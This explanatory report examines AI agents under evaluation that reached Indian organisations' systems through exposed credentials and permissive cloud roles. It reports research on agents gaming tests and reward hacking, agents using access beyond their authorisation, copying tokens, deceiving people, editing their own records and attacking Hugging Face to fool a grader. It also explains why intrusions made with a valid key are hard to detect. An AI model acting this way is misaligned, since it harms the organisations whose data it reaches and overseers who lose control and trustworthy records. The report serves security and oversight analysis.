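Developers train many agents by having them attempt large numbers of tasks, scoring the results automatically and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the scoring program checks only the final answer, an agent that used somebody else's password to reach it scores as well as one that reached it without breaking any rules. Over many rounds, training could then strengthen a habit of getting around obstacles. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score without doing the work the score was meant to measure.

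Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to detect when AI agents cheat to pass tests. They altered the tests in two collections of programming problems to contradict the written specification. An agent that followed the specification would fail, so any pass meant that it had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks, but on 2.9% of a set of shorter problems altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

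The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often some models cheated. On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and point out any faulty test. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instruction. On realistic tasks, Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase they could use to ask for human help and end the run. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9%, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. If training had just taught GPT-5 to finish by any means, a few sentences could hardly have reduced its cheating so much. The tendency to push on to the end seems strongest when an agent has no acceptable way to stop early.

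Pressure from the user can also lead agents to take shortcuts. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues gave coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks in which the user pressed for a better score. Agents often raised the visible score with shortcuts that did not improve the result on a hidden test. The rate was 97.1% for GPT-5.4 and 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents took shortcuts sooner under more pressure, and took fewer when warned against them.

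METR, the evaluator that Anthropic later invited to review its incidents, has found that how often models cheat varies greatly by task. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks but in every run on one research task. In the research tasks, the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have made cheating easier and alerted it to the possibility. An average across many tasks can therefore hide a task on which a model is almost certain to cheat.

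When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, it still found cheating, and more of it than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol is the OpenAI model that played a smaller part in the Hugging Face breach. METR estimates the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of METR's wider findings, reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

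Developers have seen similar behaviour in their own products. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI reported that in coding tests the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Lim and Neo quote a case from the same document in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, although the user had asked only to keep the job alive. They also note that Moonshot suspects training on long tasks made Kimi K3 excessively proactive.

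None of these results proves that training caused the overstepping, because the researchers tested finished models and could not retrain them differently. The best indirect evidence is a comparison of models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. AISI concluded that the specific training techniques, including training meant to instil good behaviour, played a substantial part. Moonshot's unconfirmed suspicion also points to training.

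#### Live systems mistaken for an exercise

An agent that believes its target is fictional may attack a real one without knowingly ignoring any limit. This explanation fits two of Anthropic's three July disclosures best, since Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. It fits the most serious one less well, because the model carried on despite apparent evidence that the target company was real.

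Transcripts can help test the explanation only when the model writes down what it thinks the situation is. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and described the evidence as mixed. In Lim and Neo's experiments, agents overstepped in hundreds of the 900 sessions, but no model stated outright that it was being tested, and only five sessions contained any sign of uncertainty about it. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, but there is little sign that these agents thought the jobs were make-believe.

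AI agents sometimes leave no written reasoning for the actions that most need explaining. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Even with full access to transcripts, a provider may therefore be unable to tell whether an agent mistook a live system for part of an exercise.

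#### Tests that call for hacking

Some tests ask an agent to break into a practice system, so attacking is the task and only the choice of target can be wrong. AISI gave each of its hacking tests a defined scope and rules, and did not prompt any model to cheat. It then counted how often agents attacked something outside the scope, searched the internet for the solution or otherwise broke the rules. All five models did so at times. The rates, as The Decoder read them from AISI's charts, were:

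| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt failed, but AISI said it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

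A hacking task makes an intrusion more likely and probably more skilful, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstep when nobody has mentioned hacking. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was researching public spending, and Zhang and colleagues recorded agents overstepping during routine work in every combination of model and software they tested.

### Which explanations fit the Indian cases

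CERT-In reported that the agents exceeded their tasks, read records through openings that the organisations had left, and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations, but it published little else that bears on the cause. The advisory contains nothing about motive or about what the providers had told the agents to do or avoid.

Unstated limits would fit these facts well. An agent can exceed its authorisation only if there was some limit, but that limit could have been implied. The bus example shows how an agent could read private records during a harmless research task. This explanation would be much weaker if the providers had written explicit rules against using credentials found during a task.

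Training that rewards finishing tasks is another possible explanation. Separate runs that share a tendency to keep going would tend to find the same key, even with no memory of one another. But the repetition is weak evidence for this explanation, because agents would repeatedly find an easily found key whatever their reason for searching.

There is less evidence that the agents thought they were in an exercise, or that the tests called for hacking. An agent told to break into a practice system might well have read business records, as Claude did in Anthropic's most serious case, and so might an agent gathering information for a report. Reading records without altering them looks slightly more like information gathering, but this is weak evidence, and different providers' agents may have had quite different tasks.

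To choose between the explanations, an investigator would need the task instructions, the transcripts and a description of the test environment. The model providers presumably hold all of these. CERT-In has not said whether it asked for them.

### Intent and the word "rogue"

Critics of the word "rogue" object that it suggests an agent has purposes of its own, when it may only have been completing a badly specified task. The experiments give this objection some support. Most agents in the locked-file test stopped once someone wrote down the rule, which would be unlikely if they were determined to defy people. AISI uses the word "cheating" but says this does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

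Agents sometimes register a limit and cross it anyway, rather than misunderstanding it. Kimi K3 cited the rule against editing a locked file and then looked for a way around it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each one partly by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its scope. Twenty-five of them combined overreach with some form of deception. Describing agents this way does not require believing that they have feelings or long-term ambitions.

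Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, complained that public debate about the Hugging Face breach had swung between the view that the machines "went rogue" and the view that they "only did what they were rewarded for", and considered both limited. In their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could fool it more convincingly. Ravindran and Joshi were more interested in why a company ran such a powerful group of agents in an environment that could not contain them, and looked for the answer in the commercial pressures on AI developers.

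An agent's intent changes very little for the person whose records it has read. Whatever the intent, the data has reached an outsider and the exposed key needs replacing. Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that an agent damages the user's control and trust when it exceeds its instructions, even if nothing else goes wrong. In their matched tasks, the prospect of direct harm did not reliably stop agents from overstepping. They did so in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

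The cause matters more to the developer, because it determines the fix. A missing rule is easy to add. But if a model breaks the rule anyway, as Kimi K3 did, its developer would have to change its training or stop it from reaching other people's systems.

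## The exposed credentials and settings that let the agents in

CERT-In called the weaknesses that let the agents in "conventional". Security teams have known about all of them for years, and each has a standard fix.

### Which weaknesses belong to which incidents

CERT-In mentioned application configuration, public code repositories and permissive cloud roles when it described the test cases. It also gave a longer list of weaknesses for the test cases and the criminal campaign together. Deshmukh's translation of The Hindu's article gives five items from that list. The New Indian Express adds that some of the exposed keys were in older versions of code that public repositories keep in their histories.

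| Weakness | Named for the test cases | On the list for all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials in public code | Yes | Yes |
| Credentials in application configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Permissive cloud roles | Yes | Yes |
| Disused or test APIs that outsiders can still reach | No | Yes |
| Payment keys stored in plain text | No | Yes |
| Internet-facing admin pages without multi-factor authentication | No | Yes |

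The last three probably come from the criminal campaign, because CERT-In left them out of its account of the test cases. Payment keys are also more useful to thieves than to a developer's test agent. But CERT-In used only one sentence to describe how the agents got in, and it may be incomplete, so a test agent could also have used a forgotten API.

### Application configuration

Programs log in with keys and tokens, which work like passwords but are long strings of characters that nobody has to type. An online shop, for example, needs one credential to read its customer database and another to take payments. It keeps them in its application configuration, the settings that the program reads when it starts. The configuration usually also holds connection settings, such as the database's address and account name. A stranger who finds a password there can therefore often see which system it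 opens, and the password would be of little use without that information.

Configuration should stay on a company's servers, but it can leak when an administrator puts the configuration file in a public folder on the web server, or when the software that builds a website copies secret settings into its pages. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the code that about 10 million websites send to visitors' browsers. They found 1,748 working keys for 14 services and confirmed each one with a harmless request to the service.

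Most of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. Of those, 62% were in bundles, which build tools make by combining many files into one. Some companies told the researchers that their tools had copied all their settings into the bundle, including private ones that the page never used. A company that checks only its source code will miss such a leak, because the source code refers to a key by name and the build tool fills in the real value later. Scanning the finished bundle before release would catch it. A company can also set its database to accept connections only from its own servers, so that a leaked password doesn't work from anywhere else.

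### Public code repositories

Many code repositories are public so that other people can use or improve the code. A developer may write a key into a program for a quick test and forget to remove it, or a company may make a private repository public without checking its history. One company told Demir and colleagues that a former developer had exposed its credentials, and that the flaw had survived because the current platform began as a copy of the old code.

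Some leaks happen when staff publish work code from personal accounts. In July 2026 GitHub (2026), the largest host of public code, described a monitoring tool that can trace such leaks through employees' work email addresses.

A key's permissions determine what it opens. In 2016 attackers found one of Uber's keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in public code on GitHub and used it to reach private data about 57 million users. Demir and colleagues found that their 119 working GitHub tokens could reach 9,720 repositories, of which 4,270 were private. One token alone opened 3,496. Private code often contains further credentials, so one leak can lead to others.

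GitHub's push protection feature now checks new code for recognisable keys and, by default, stops developers from publishing them in public repositories. Still, *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reported that roughly 200,000 of the 500,000 had appeared after GitHub turned the feature on by default. A more thorough fix is to keep credentials out of the code and in a secrets manager, a separate service from which the program fetches them when it runs.

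### Permissive cloud roles

A cloud role is a set of permissions that a company gives to a program or user on a cloud service. A program that produces a monthly sales report may need to read only one table but have a role that lets it read every database the company has. Roles often become too broad. For example, a developer may grant full access to a program that keeps failing with an "access denied" message, and nobody narrows the permissions afterwards.

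A leaked credential can do more damage when it carries broad permissions. Demir and colleagues found an AWS key belonging to a bank that regulators consider critical to global finance. The key gave full control of several services, including databases and the store for the bank's other secrets. Another key, in a website's public code, gave access to the management system of a school safety platform that held threat assessments of pupils.

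Owners can misjudge how much a key allows. One developer of firmware, the software built into electronic devices, assured the researchers that an exposed key could only read public repositories. The developer then checked, found that the key had full access, and revoked it.

Replacing a leaked key does not fix the role behind it, because the new key has the same excessive permissions. If a role admits outsiders directly, there may be no key to replace. The company has to narrow the role, ideally by starting with no permissions and adding only those the program turns out to need. Demir and colleagues recommend that service providers issue keys this way by default. Thousands of customers would then not each have to get it right themselves.

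### Disused APIs, payment keys and admin pages

An API lets one program request data or actions from another. Companies keep old APIs running because a customer may still depend on them, and they forget to shut down test versions. Either kind may connect to real data without the login checks that protect the current version. Companies can fix this by keeping an up-to-date list of every API and making someone responsible for switching off those no longer needed.

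A payment key can let a program take payments, issue refunds or look up transactions, depending on its permissions. If a company stores the key in a plain-text file, anyone who can open the file can use the key. Of the 1,748 keys that Demir and colleagues confirmed, 277 were for Stripe, an American payment company, and 134 for Razorpay, an Indian one. One business explained that its customers had pasted secret Stripe keys into a field meant for publishable keys, which are safe to show on a web page.

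Encryption protects a stored key only if the means of decrypting it is kept somewhere else. About a third of the exposures in the study were in an encoded form that looks scrambled but anyone can reverse. One developer had disguised a key so that scanning tools wouldn't flag it.

An admin page lets staff control a system from a web browser. If the page is open to the internet and requires only a password, one leaked or guessed password gives an outsider the same control. Multi-factor authentication adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Companies can also limit the page to their own network. Zee Business reported that CERT-In's April advisory had already covered multi-factor authentication, internet-facing systems and redundant services.

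Multi-factor authentication would not have stopped an agent that used a leaked API key, because programs use those keys with no person present to supply a code. The defences for API keys are narrow permissions, short lifetimes and restrictions on where the key works.

### One credential in separate operations

CERT-In reported that agents had re-derived and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations, but it did not define "re-deriving". The term most naturally means that an agent worked the credential out again from the exposed material, for example by finding the same configuration file and reading the key from it, instead of using a saved copy.

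Agents in separate runs can follow the same clues to the same key without coordinating. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, agents passed stolen credentials to one another.

The repeated use means that the key's owner had not revoked it after the first operation, which isn't surprising, since none of the organisations had noticed the access. CERT-In has not disclosed how much time passed between the operations, or whether they involved one provider or several. Two runs by the same provider a few minutes apart would be weak evidence of how easy the key was to find. If two companies' agents had found it independently, it must have been very easy to find, and other people had probably found it too. In either case, the end of a provider's test does not make the key safe.

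### Why deleting a key is not enough

Deleting a key from a file removes only that copy. The service that issued the key will still accept it, because the service checks keys against its own records. Other copies may survive in the repository's history, other people's downloads and public archives. If an agent used the key during a test, the provider's transcript may also contain a copy.

In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) compared successive archived copies of 111 million public repositories to find cases where developers had rewritten the history. In about 75,000 repositories, developers had removed files whose names suggested passwords or private keys. A manual check of a random sample confirmed that the files had held sensitive information. All of that information was still in the archive, and they concluded that only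 replacing the exposed credentials fully restores security.

To revoke a key properly, a company creates a new one, puts it into every program that used the old one and then disables the old one. Companies put this off because a forgotten program may stop working. *Leaked and Still Live*, a study by Truffle Security, which sells secret-scanning software, found that most developers who tried to fix a leak overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, none of which disables the key.

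Demir and colleagues measured the same gap when they warned the owners of the keys they had found. Within two weeks, the number of exposures on the websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After about six months, 660 keys still worked, but visible exposures had risen again to 1,019. The researchers think some sites had republished the keys by accident.

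Even a cybersecurity agency can struggle to revoke leaked credentials. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for CISA, the American counterpart of CERT-In, had published the agency's cloud keys on a public GitHub account. Days later, CISA was still trying to invalidate the credentials. One of them, a token with administrator rights, still worked two days after the first report, according to Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days*.

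### How many secrets are exposed, and for how long

The best academic figures on how long keys stay exposed come from Demir and colleagues, who searched earlier copies of the same web pages for the working keys they had found. The keys had been visible for 12 months on average, and some for the full five years the researchers could check. Only about 10% disappeared within the first month. The true number of exposed keys is certainly higher than 1,748, because the study covered 14 services and only each site's landing page.

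Indian websites made up 4.7% of those the study examined but 15.7% of those with exposed keys. Including Razorpay, which mostly serves Indian businesses, may have raised India's share, but only 166 of the 9,804 affected sites exposed a Razorpay key, so it can't explain most of the difference. Once warned, Indian sites revoked keys at the second-highest rate, after Italian sites.

Public code contains many more secrets than web pages do, though most of the counts come from companies with products to sell. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, counted 23.8 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how agents handle credentials, calls this "a vendor measurement, not a census", because the total depends on what the company's detectors recognise and how it treats duplicates, and a detected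 secret may never have worked. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) gives the 2025 count as 28.65 million and the increase as 34%. The two published totals differ by only about 20%, so GitGuardian may have revised its figure for 2024.

The table compares these counts with others, including one from Abdullahi (2026), in *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials*.

| Count | Where | Confirmed as working? | Source |
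|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million secret leaks in 2024 | GitHub | Not stated | GitHub |
| 28.65 million new secrets in 2025 | Public GitHub code | No | GitGuardian, in Cankurt |
| More than 500,000 credentials, reported in October 2026 | Public GitHub repositories | Yes | Arghire |
| 22,000 secrets in autumn 2025 | GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code hosts | Yes | Truffle Security |
| Credentials in 28,000 repositories, reported in August 2026 | Exposed Git repositories | Yes | Abdullahi |
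| 1,748 keys in September 2025 | Web pages | Yes | Demir and colleagues |

The counts in the tens of millions are a poor guide to how many exposed credentials work. Demir and colleagues' own pattern search found about 2 million candidates, but fewer than one in a thousand worked, mainly because one loose pattern matched many kinds of harmless identifiers. The counts of working credentials are much smaller, but each one could let someone in.

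Keys in public code also seem to keep working for a long time. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of the secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. This figure also comes from a vendor, but it fits the academic finding that owners often remove a key from view without revoking it.

Credentials also turn up in places that few companies think to check, such as public AI training data. Cankurt cites a Truffle Security scan that found 221,303 working credentials in such data on Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's agents also found users' credentials on Hugging Face in July.

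### Whether agents change the risk

The Indian cases can be seen as ordinary carelessness. Deshmukh's translation calls the weaknesses "hygiene issues" and compares them to leaving the front door unlocked or writing a password on a sticky note. Any intruder could have used these openings, and human intruders may have done so before the agents arrived. The fixes are the same whoever the intruder is, but they are harder than the word "hygiene" suggests. A large organisation may have thousands of keys in programs that nobody fully understands, and the American agency that advises others on security could not quickly revoke its own keys.

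The other view is that agents make old weaknesses more dangerous. Kanchwala reports in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* that CERT-In said the agents found and exploited the gaps faster and at greater scale than human attackers. However, the agency's only figures on speed are for the criminal campaign, and it published no figures on how widely the test agents searched.

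People could search for leaked keys cheaply and on a large scale before AI agents existed. Demir and colleagues scanned 10 million websites with a free, publicly available tool. But a scanner only lists keys, and someone still has to work out what each one opens and whether that system is of interest. An agent can do this work too, at little cost per key, so a small company can no longer count on its leaked key being ignored because it isn't worth a human attacker's time.

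The test cases also widen the range of possible intruders. Companies used to worry mainly about people who wanted something from them, but an agent with an unrelated research task may use a company's key because it helps to finish the task, even if the company has nothing worth stealing. Most agents probably leave such keys alone, as they did in the great majority of Lim and Neo's sessions. But AI companies run their agents so many times that even rare behaviour can affect many organisations.

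Agents therefore make these weaknesses more urgent to fix, though the fixes are not new. In its May blueprint, CERT-In (2026) had already warned that how long weak credentials stay discoverable becomes a critical risk as attackers get faster. Leaving a key on a web page for a year was always a mistake, but something is now more likely to find and use it in that time. How much more likely depends partly on whether agents find keys that ordinary scanners miss, and CERT-In has published nothing about that.

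## Why the Indian organisations did not notice

CERT-In did not explain why the Indian organisations failed to detect the agents. But the agents got in using exposed credentials and overly broad cloud roles and, as far as is known, only read records. Such access is hard for any organisation to detect.

### How intrusion detection works

Most business systems keep logs of events such as logins, database queries and file downloads. An entry typically gives the time, the account and the network address of the computer that made the request. Detection software checks the logs, network traffic and activity on staff computers, and raises an alert when something matches a rule. Staff then decide whether the alert matters.

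Some rules match known signs of attack, such as catalogued malware or a connection from an address criminals have used before. Others compare activity with a baseline, which is the normal activity for that account or system. A baseline rule might raise an alert if a clerk who usually opens 20 files a day opened 5,000. Baseline rules can catch unfamiliar attacks, but they cause more false alarms because people often do unusual things for good reasons.

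An intrusion goes unnoticed if the system doesn't log it, no rule matches it or staff misjudge the alert. At OpenAI in June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, but staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue.

### Why a working key raises little suspicion

A service lets in any program that presents a valid key, whether the key's owner or a stranger is using it. Such access involves no run of failed passwords, no malware and no attack on a software flaw, so rules that look for known signs of attack have nothing to match. A permissive cloud role also removes the "access denied" errors that an intruder with narrow permissions would keep causing, which staff can watch for.

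When a stranger logs in to a personal account, the account holder often gets a warning and knows whether the login was theirs. There is no such person to ask about a program's key. The program may use the key thousands of times a day, and nobody checks each use.

An intrusion that uses credentials or unnecessary permissions can leave entries in several logs, but the entries look like ordinary business. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis overstated the problem when he told Business Standard that such access makes an intrusion "invisible to any security measures". Human intruders also take advantage of this resemblance. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that sells breach investigations, found that intruders who stayed hidden for more than a year often preferred legitimate credentials to custom malware.

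Reading records is also harder to notice than most of what criminals do. In ransomware attacks, criminals typically lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Mandiant found that victims first learned of these attacks from the attacker in 44% of cases, noticed the attack themselves in 41% and heard from someone else in 15%. An agent gathering information for a task sends no ransom note. It leaves the records in place and unchanged, so no customer complains and no program crashes.

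A visible failure can draw attention to agents that would otherwise have carried on. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed events from OpenAI's own conference presentation. Agents had controlled the company's internal software service since 26 June. On 4 July their activity overloaded it and caused an outage, and OpenAI then revoked the credentials they had compromised. If the agents had made fewer requests, they might have kept their access for longer.

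Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion into its systems, but the agents there were much more conspicuous than the ones CERT-In described. Axios reported that they used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped, and in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) it credited its own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis. A business without such tools would have had far less chance of spotting an agent that logged in with a valid key and read a few records.

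### Records that could have shown the access

The invented bus company, whose database key an agent found in public code, is a useful example of what an organisation might learn from each kind of record. Suppose the company's website uses the key every night from the company's own server to read about 300 rows. One afternoon the agent uses the same key from a rented server in another country and reads 12 rows, one for each month of 2025.

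| Record | What it could show | What the company would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or database access log | Someone used the key in the afternoon to read passenger figures | A setting that logs reads as well as changes, and a regular review |
| Source address | The request came from outside the company | A list of the addresses that normally use the key, and an alert for any other |
| Query volume | Nothing unusual, because 12 rows is fewer than 300 | A baseline for the key, and an intruder who reads far more than the website does |
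| Decoy credential | A stranger had read the configuration file and tried a key from it | A fake key already in the file, and an alert on its use |

Access logs are the most basic of these records, but they may not exist. Cloud services commonly log administrative changes, such as adding a new user, by default. Many don't log reads of individual files or rows unless the customer turns that setting on, often at extra cost. A company that never turned it on may have no record of what an agent read.

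Source addresses are probably the best clue when the key belongs to a program, because a program usually runs in only a few places. They are less useful if the organisation's own software moves between cloud servers and its addresses keep changing. A list of known criminal addresses would probably not help, since an AI company has no reason to run its tests from one of them.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends that companies look for departures from normal behaviour, including unusual bulk operations through APIs and suspicious use of the tokens that connect online services. An alert on bulk operations might catch an agent that copied a whole customer table, but it would not catch one that looked up a few customers. CERT-In did not publish how many records the agents read, so outsiders can't tell whether such alerts would have helped.

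A decoy credential looks like a real key but opens nothing. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to use it deserves attention. The company has to plant the decoy before the leak, where an intruder would look. Even then, an agent that tries the real key first may never try the decoy. If the file containing the decoy is public, automated scanners may also set off the alert. That alert would still be useful, because the company would learn that outsiders could read a file it may have believed was private.

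Ganesh Iyer of Trellix, another security vendor, advised Indian businesses that use AI-based defences to ask for concrete evidence that those defences can detect misuse of a valid credential. His company sells such products, but the test is sensible because software that detects only malware would miss the bus company's intruder.

The Indian victims may have had some of these records without looking at them. If so, CERT-In's introductory statement that they "could not detect" the access is too strong, because an organisation with the right logs could have detected it by reviewing them. CERT-In did not say which logs the victims kept.

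### Why "none detected" is not a detection rate

Every disclosed case reached CERT-In through a model provider, so these cases may not be typical of all intrusions by agents under evaluation. They therefore do not show that Indian organisations never notice when such an agent enters their systems.

An organisation that noticed a stranger using its key might have disabled the key and handled the matter as an ordinary breach, probably without knowing that the stranger was an AI agent under test. If it reported the breach, its report would have been one among the millions of incidents CERT-In might handle that year. If it shut the agent out before the agent read anything, the provider might later have found nothing in its transcripts that it considered worth disclosing.

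In each of the three situations below, whose numbers are invented, CERT-In would receive the same ten disclosures and could truthfully write that none of the victims had detected the access.

| | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions by test agents | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| Victim noticed and handled it as an ordinary breach | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Victim did not notice; provider disclosed it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
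| Nobody noticed | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Share that victims detected | 0% | 75% | 10% |

In situation B, victims catch three out of four intrusions, but none of the ones they catch are among the disclosed cases. In situation C, victims catch few intrusions, and the ten disclosed cases are a small part of the problem. The advisory does not contain enough information to tell these situations apart.

The Hugging Face breach shows that a victim can detect an intrusion without learning whose agent was responsible. The company reported the attack to law enforcement as the work of an unknown party, according to The Record, and learned of OpenAI's role only after OpenAI contacted it about some credentials.

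The same case also suggests a limit to this selection effect. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team had independently found signs of the activity, so the provider and the victim had each discovered part of the same incident. If providers search their transcripts without regard to what victims know, they should sometimes find intrusions that the victims had already noticed. CERT-In reported no such case in India.

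That absence means more if there were many victims. Suppose that half of all victims notice and the providers' disclosures are a random selection of intrusions. With three victims, the chance that none noticed would be one in eight, which is not very surprising. With ten, it would be about one in a thousand, and the finding would be good evidence that victims usually miss this kind of access. CERT-In did not publish the number of victims or say how the providers chose which cases to disclose.

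CERT-In also did not explain how it established that nobody had noticed. It may have asked each organisation, or it may have found only that none had filed a report. In the second case, it would have missed any organisation that noticed the access and changed its key without reporting it.

Some press reports blur the finding further. The Reuters report in The Straits Times kept CERT-In's "none", but Business Standard claimed that "most" of the companies were unaware. *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026), published by Rediff on 24 October, repeats that claim, but it is a nearly identical article by the same reporter and so not a second source. If "most" were right, at least one victim would have noticed, and its methods would be well worth studying, but the advisory mentions no such victim.

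### How long intrusions usually go unnoticed

The most detailed current figures come from Mandiant, which has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need better detection. They cover the attacks it investigated around the world in 2025, not India specifically. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated a company.

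Victims fairly often hear of an intrusion from someone else, as all the known Indian victims did. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers in the remaining 14%. The median time to discovery was nine days when organisations detected the intrusion themselves and 25 days when they learned of it from outside.

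These figures probably make detection look better than it is. Mandiant's sample leaves out intrusions that were never discovered, because nobody hires an investigator for those. Many of its cases also involved more conspicuous methods than a valid login. In 32% of the cases, for instance, the attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw.

The length of an intrusion may also matter less when the intruder is an agent under evaluation, because an agent could log in, read what it needs and finish its task within minutes. The time between the access and when the owner learns of it would be a more useful measure, but CERT-In has not published this figure for the Indian cases.

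When an organisation learns of an intrusion late, the logs that recorded it may already have been deleted. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs and considers it too short, because the intrusions it linked to the hidden program BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, so an organisation that kept its logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save the relevant entries.

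Without logs, a victim can't establish for itself what an intruder read. Mandiant warns that the victim may then have to assume the worst and disclose a larger theft than took place. Indian rules set how long organisations must keep logs, but CERT-In has not said whether the victims still had theirs when the disclosures arrived. If they did not, the model provider's transcript may be the only remaining record of whose data the agent read.

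## How the AI companies reported the access, and what was left out

Everything the public knows about the Indian test cases comes from the AI companies' own records. The companies passed information from those records to CERT-In, which published a short account without names. Whole intrusions could have been left out in the process, as could details of the ones CERT-In heard about.

### From the test run to the advisory

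CERT-In described the process only in outline, saying that model providers found the access in internal reviews and chose to disclose it. Cases in other countries help show the steps in more detail.

A provider can report only what it has a record of. A full transcript contains each command the agent ran and the result it received. For the invented bus company, it would show the agent opening the configuration file, logging in to the database with the key and receiving 12 rows. CERT-In referred to "recorded activity", which suggests that the providers had such records. If a tester keeps only the final answers, it may still have the table of passenger numbers, but nobody will be able to tell how the agent got them.

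An agent may also alter the records of its actions. Tewari (2026) recounts in *Agentic AI* that, in the British incident, Claude Mythos 5 used several fake identities to deceive real people, tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and then modified its earlier records. Testers therefore need a log that the agent can't edit.

Someone then has to find the right transcript. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of them. That is too many for people to read, so such a review has to rely on automated filters. A filter built to catch attacks on software flaws could easily miss the bus company's intruder, whose transcript shows a normal login and a successful query. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of its report, TechCrunch noted that CERT-In described no such attacks in India and that the agents seemed to have used "the access left lying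 around". Providers may therefore miss cases like the Indian ones for much the same reason that victims do.

A reviewer who finds the login must work out whether the system was real and who owned it. In Anthropic's most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. A transcript may also give only an IP address, which often belongs to a cloud company rather than the customer renting the server. The server's location doesn't show whether the owner is Indian, because an Indian business may keep its data in Singapore and a foreign one in Mumbai. A web address ending in .in or a company name in the configuration file would help. But the reviewer shouldn't log in again for more clues, because that would be another unauthorised access. The cloud company could identify its customer if the AI company asked. If nobody can identify the owner, CERT-In may never hear of the case,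 and the key will probably stay exposed.

The provider then decides whether to report the access, to whom and in how much detail. Its own criteria can exclude a case, just as OpenAI's criteria at first excluded the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites The Verge, Google's Gemini model guessed credentials during a test in May and got into the websites of three real companies, but Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google said that the model had stopped each time and that the episode was not misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. A company that reaches this conclusion may see little reason to tell a government.

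CERT-In then condensed the disclosures into an advisory for people who run computer systems. It gave the test cases little more than one paragraph.

Even modest losses at each step add up. If 80% of cases passed each of the four steps before a report reaches CERT-In (recording, review, identification and the decision to report), the agency would hear of only about 41% of intrusions. The 80% is invented for illustration, and the real rates could be much better or worse.

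In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the intrusion and the public announcement, and the Australian government did not know about the intrusion for the first 84. For the Indian cases, only the last date in the sequence, 15 October, is public.

### What is missing from the advisory

The table compares what CERT-In published about the test cases with what it left out. The Hacker News, TechCrunch and The Hindu, whose article Deshmukh translated, each pointed out some of these omissions.

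| Subject | What CERT-In published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
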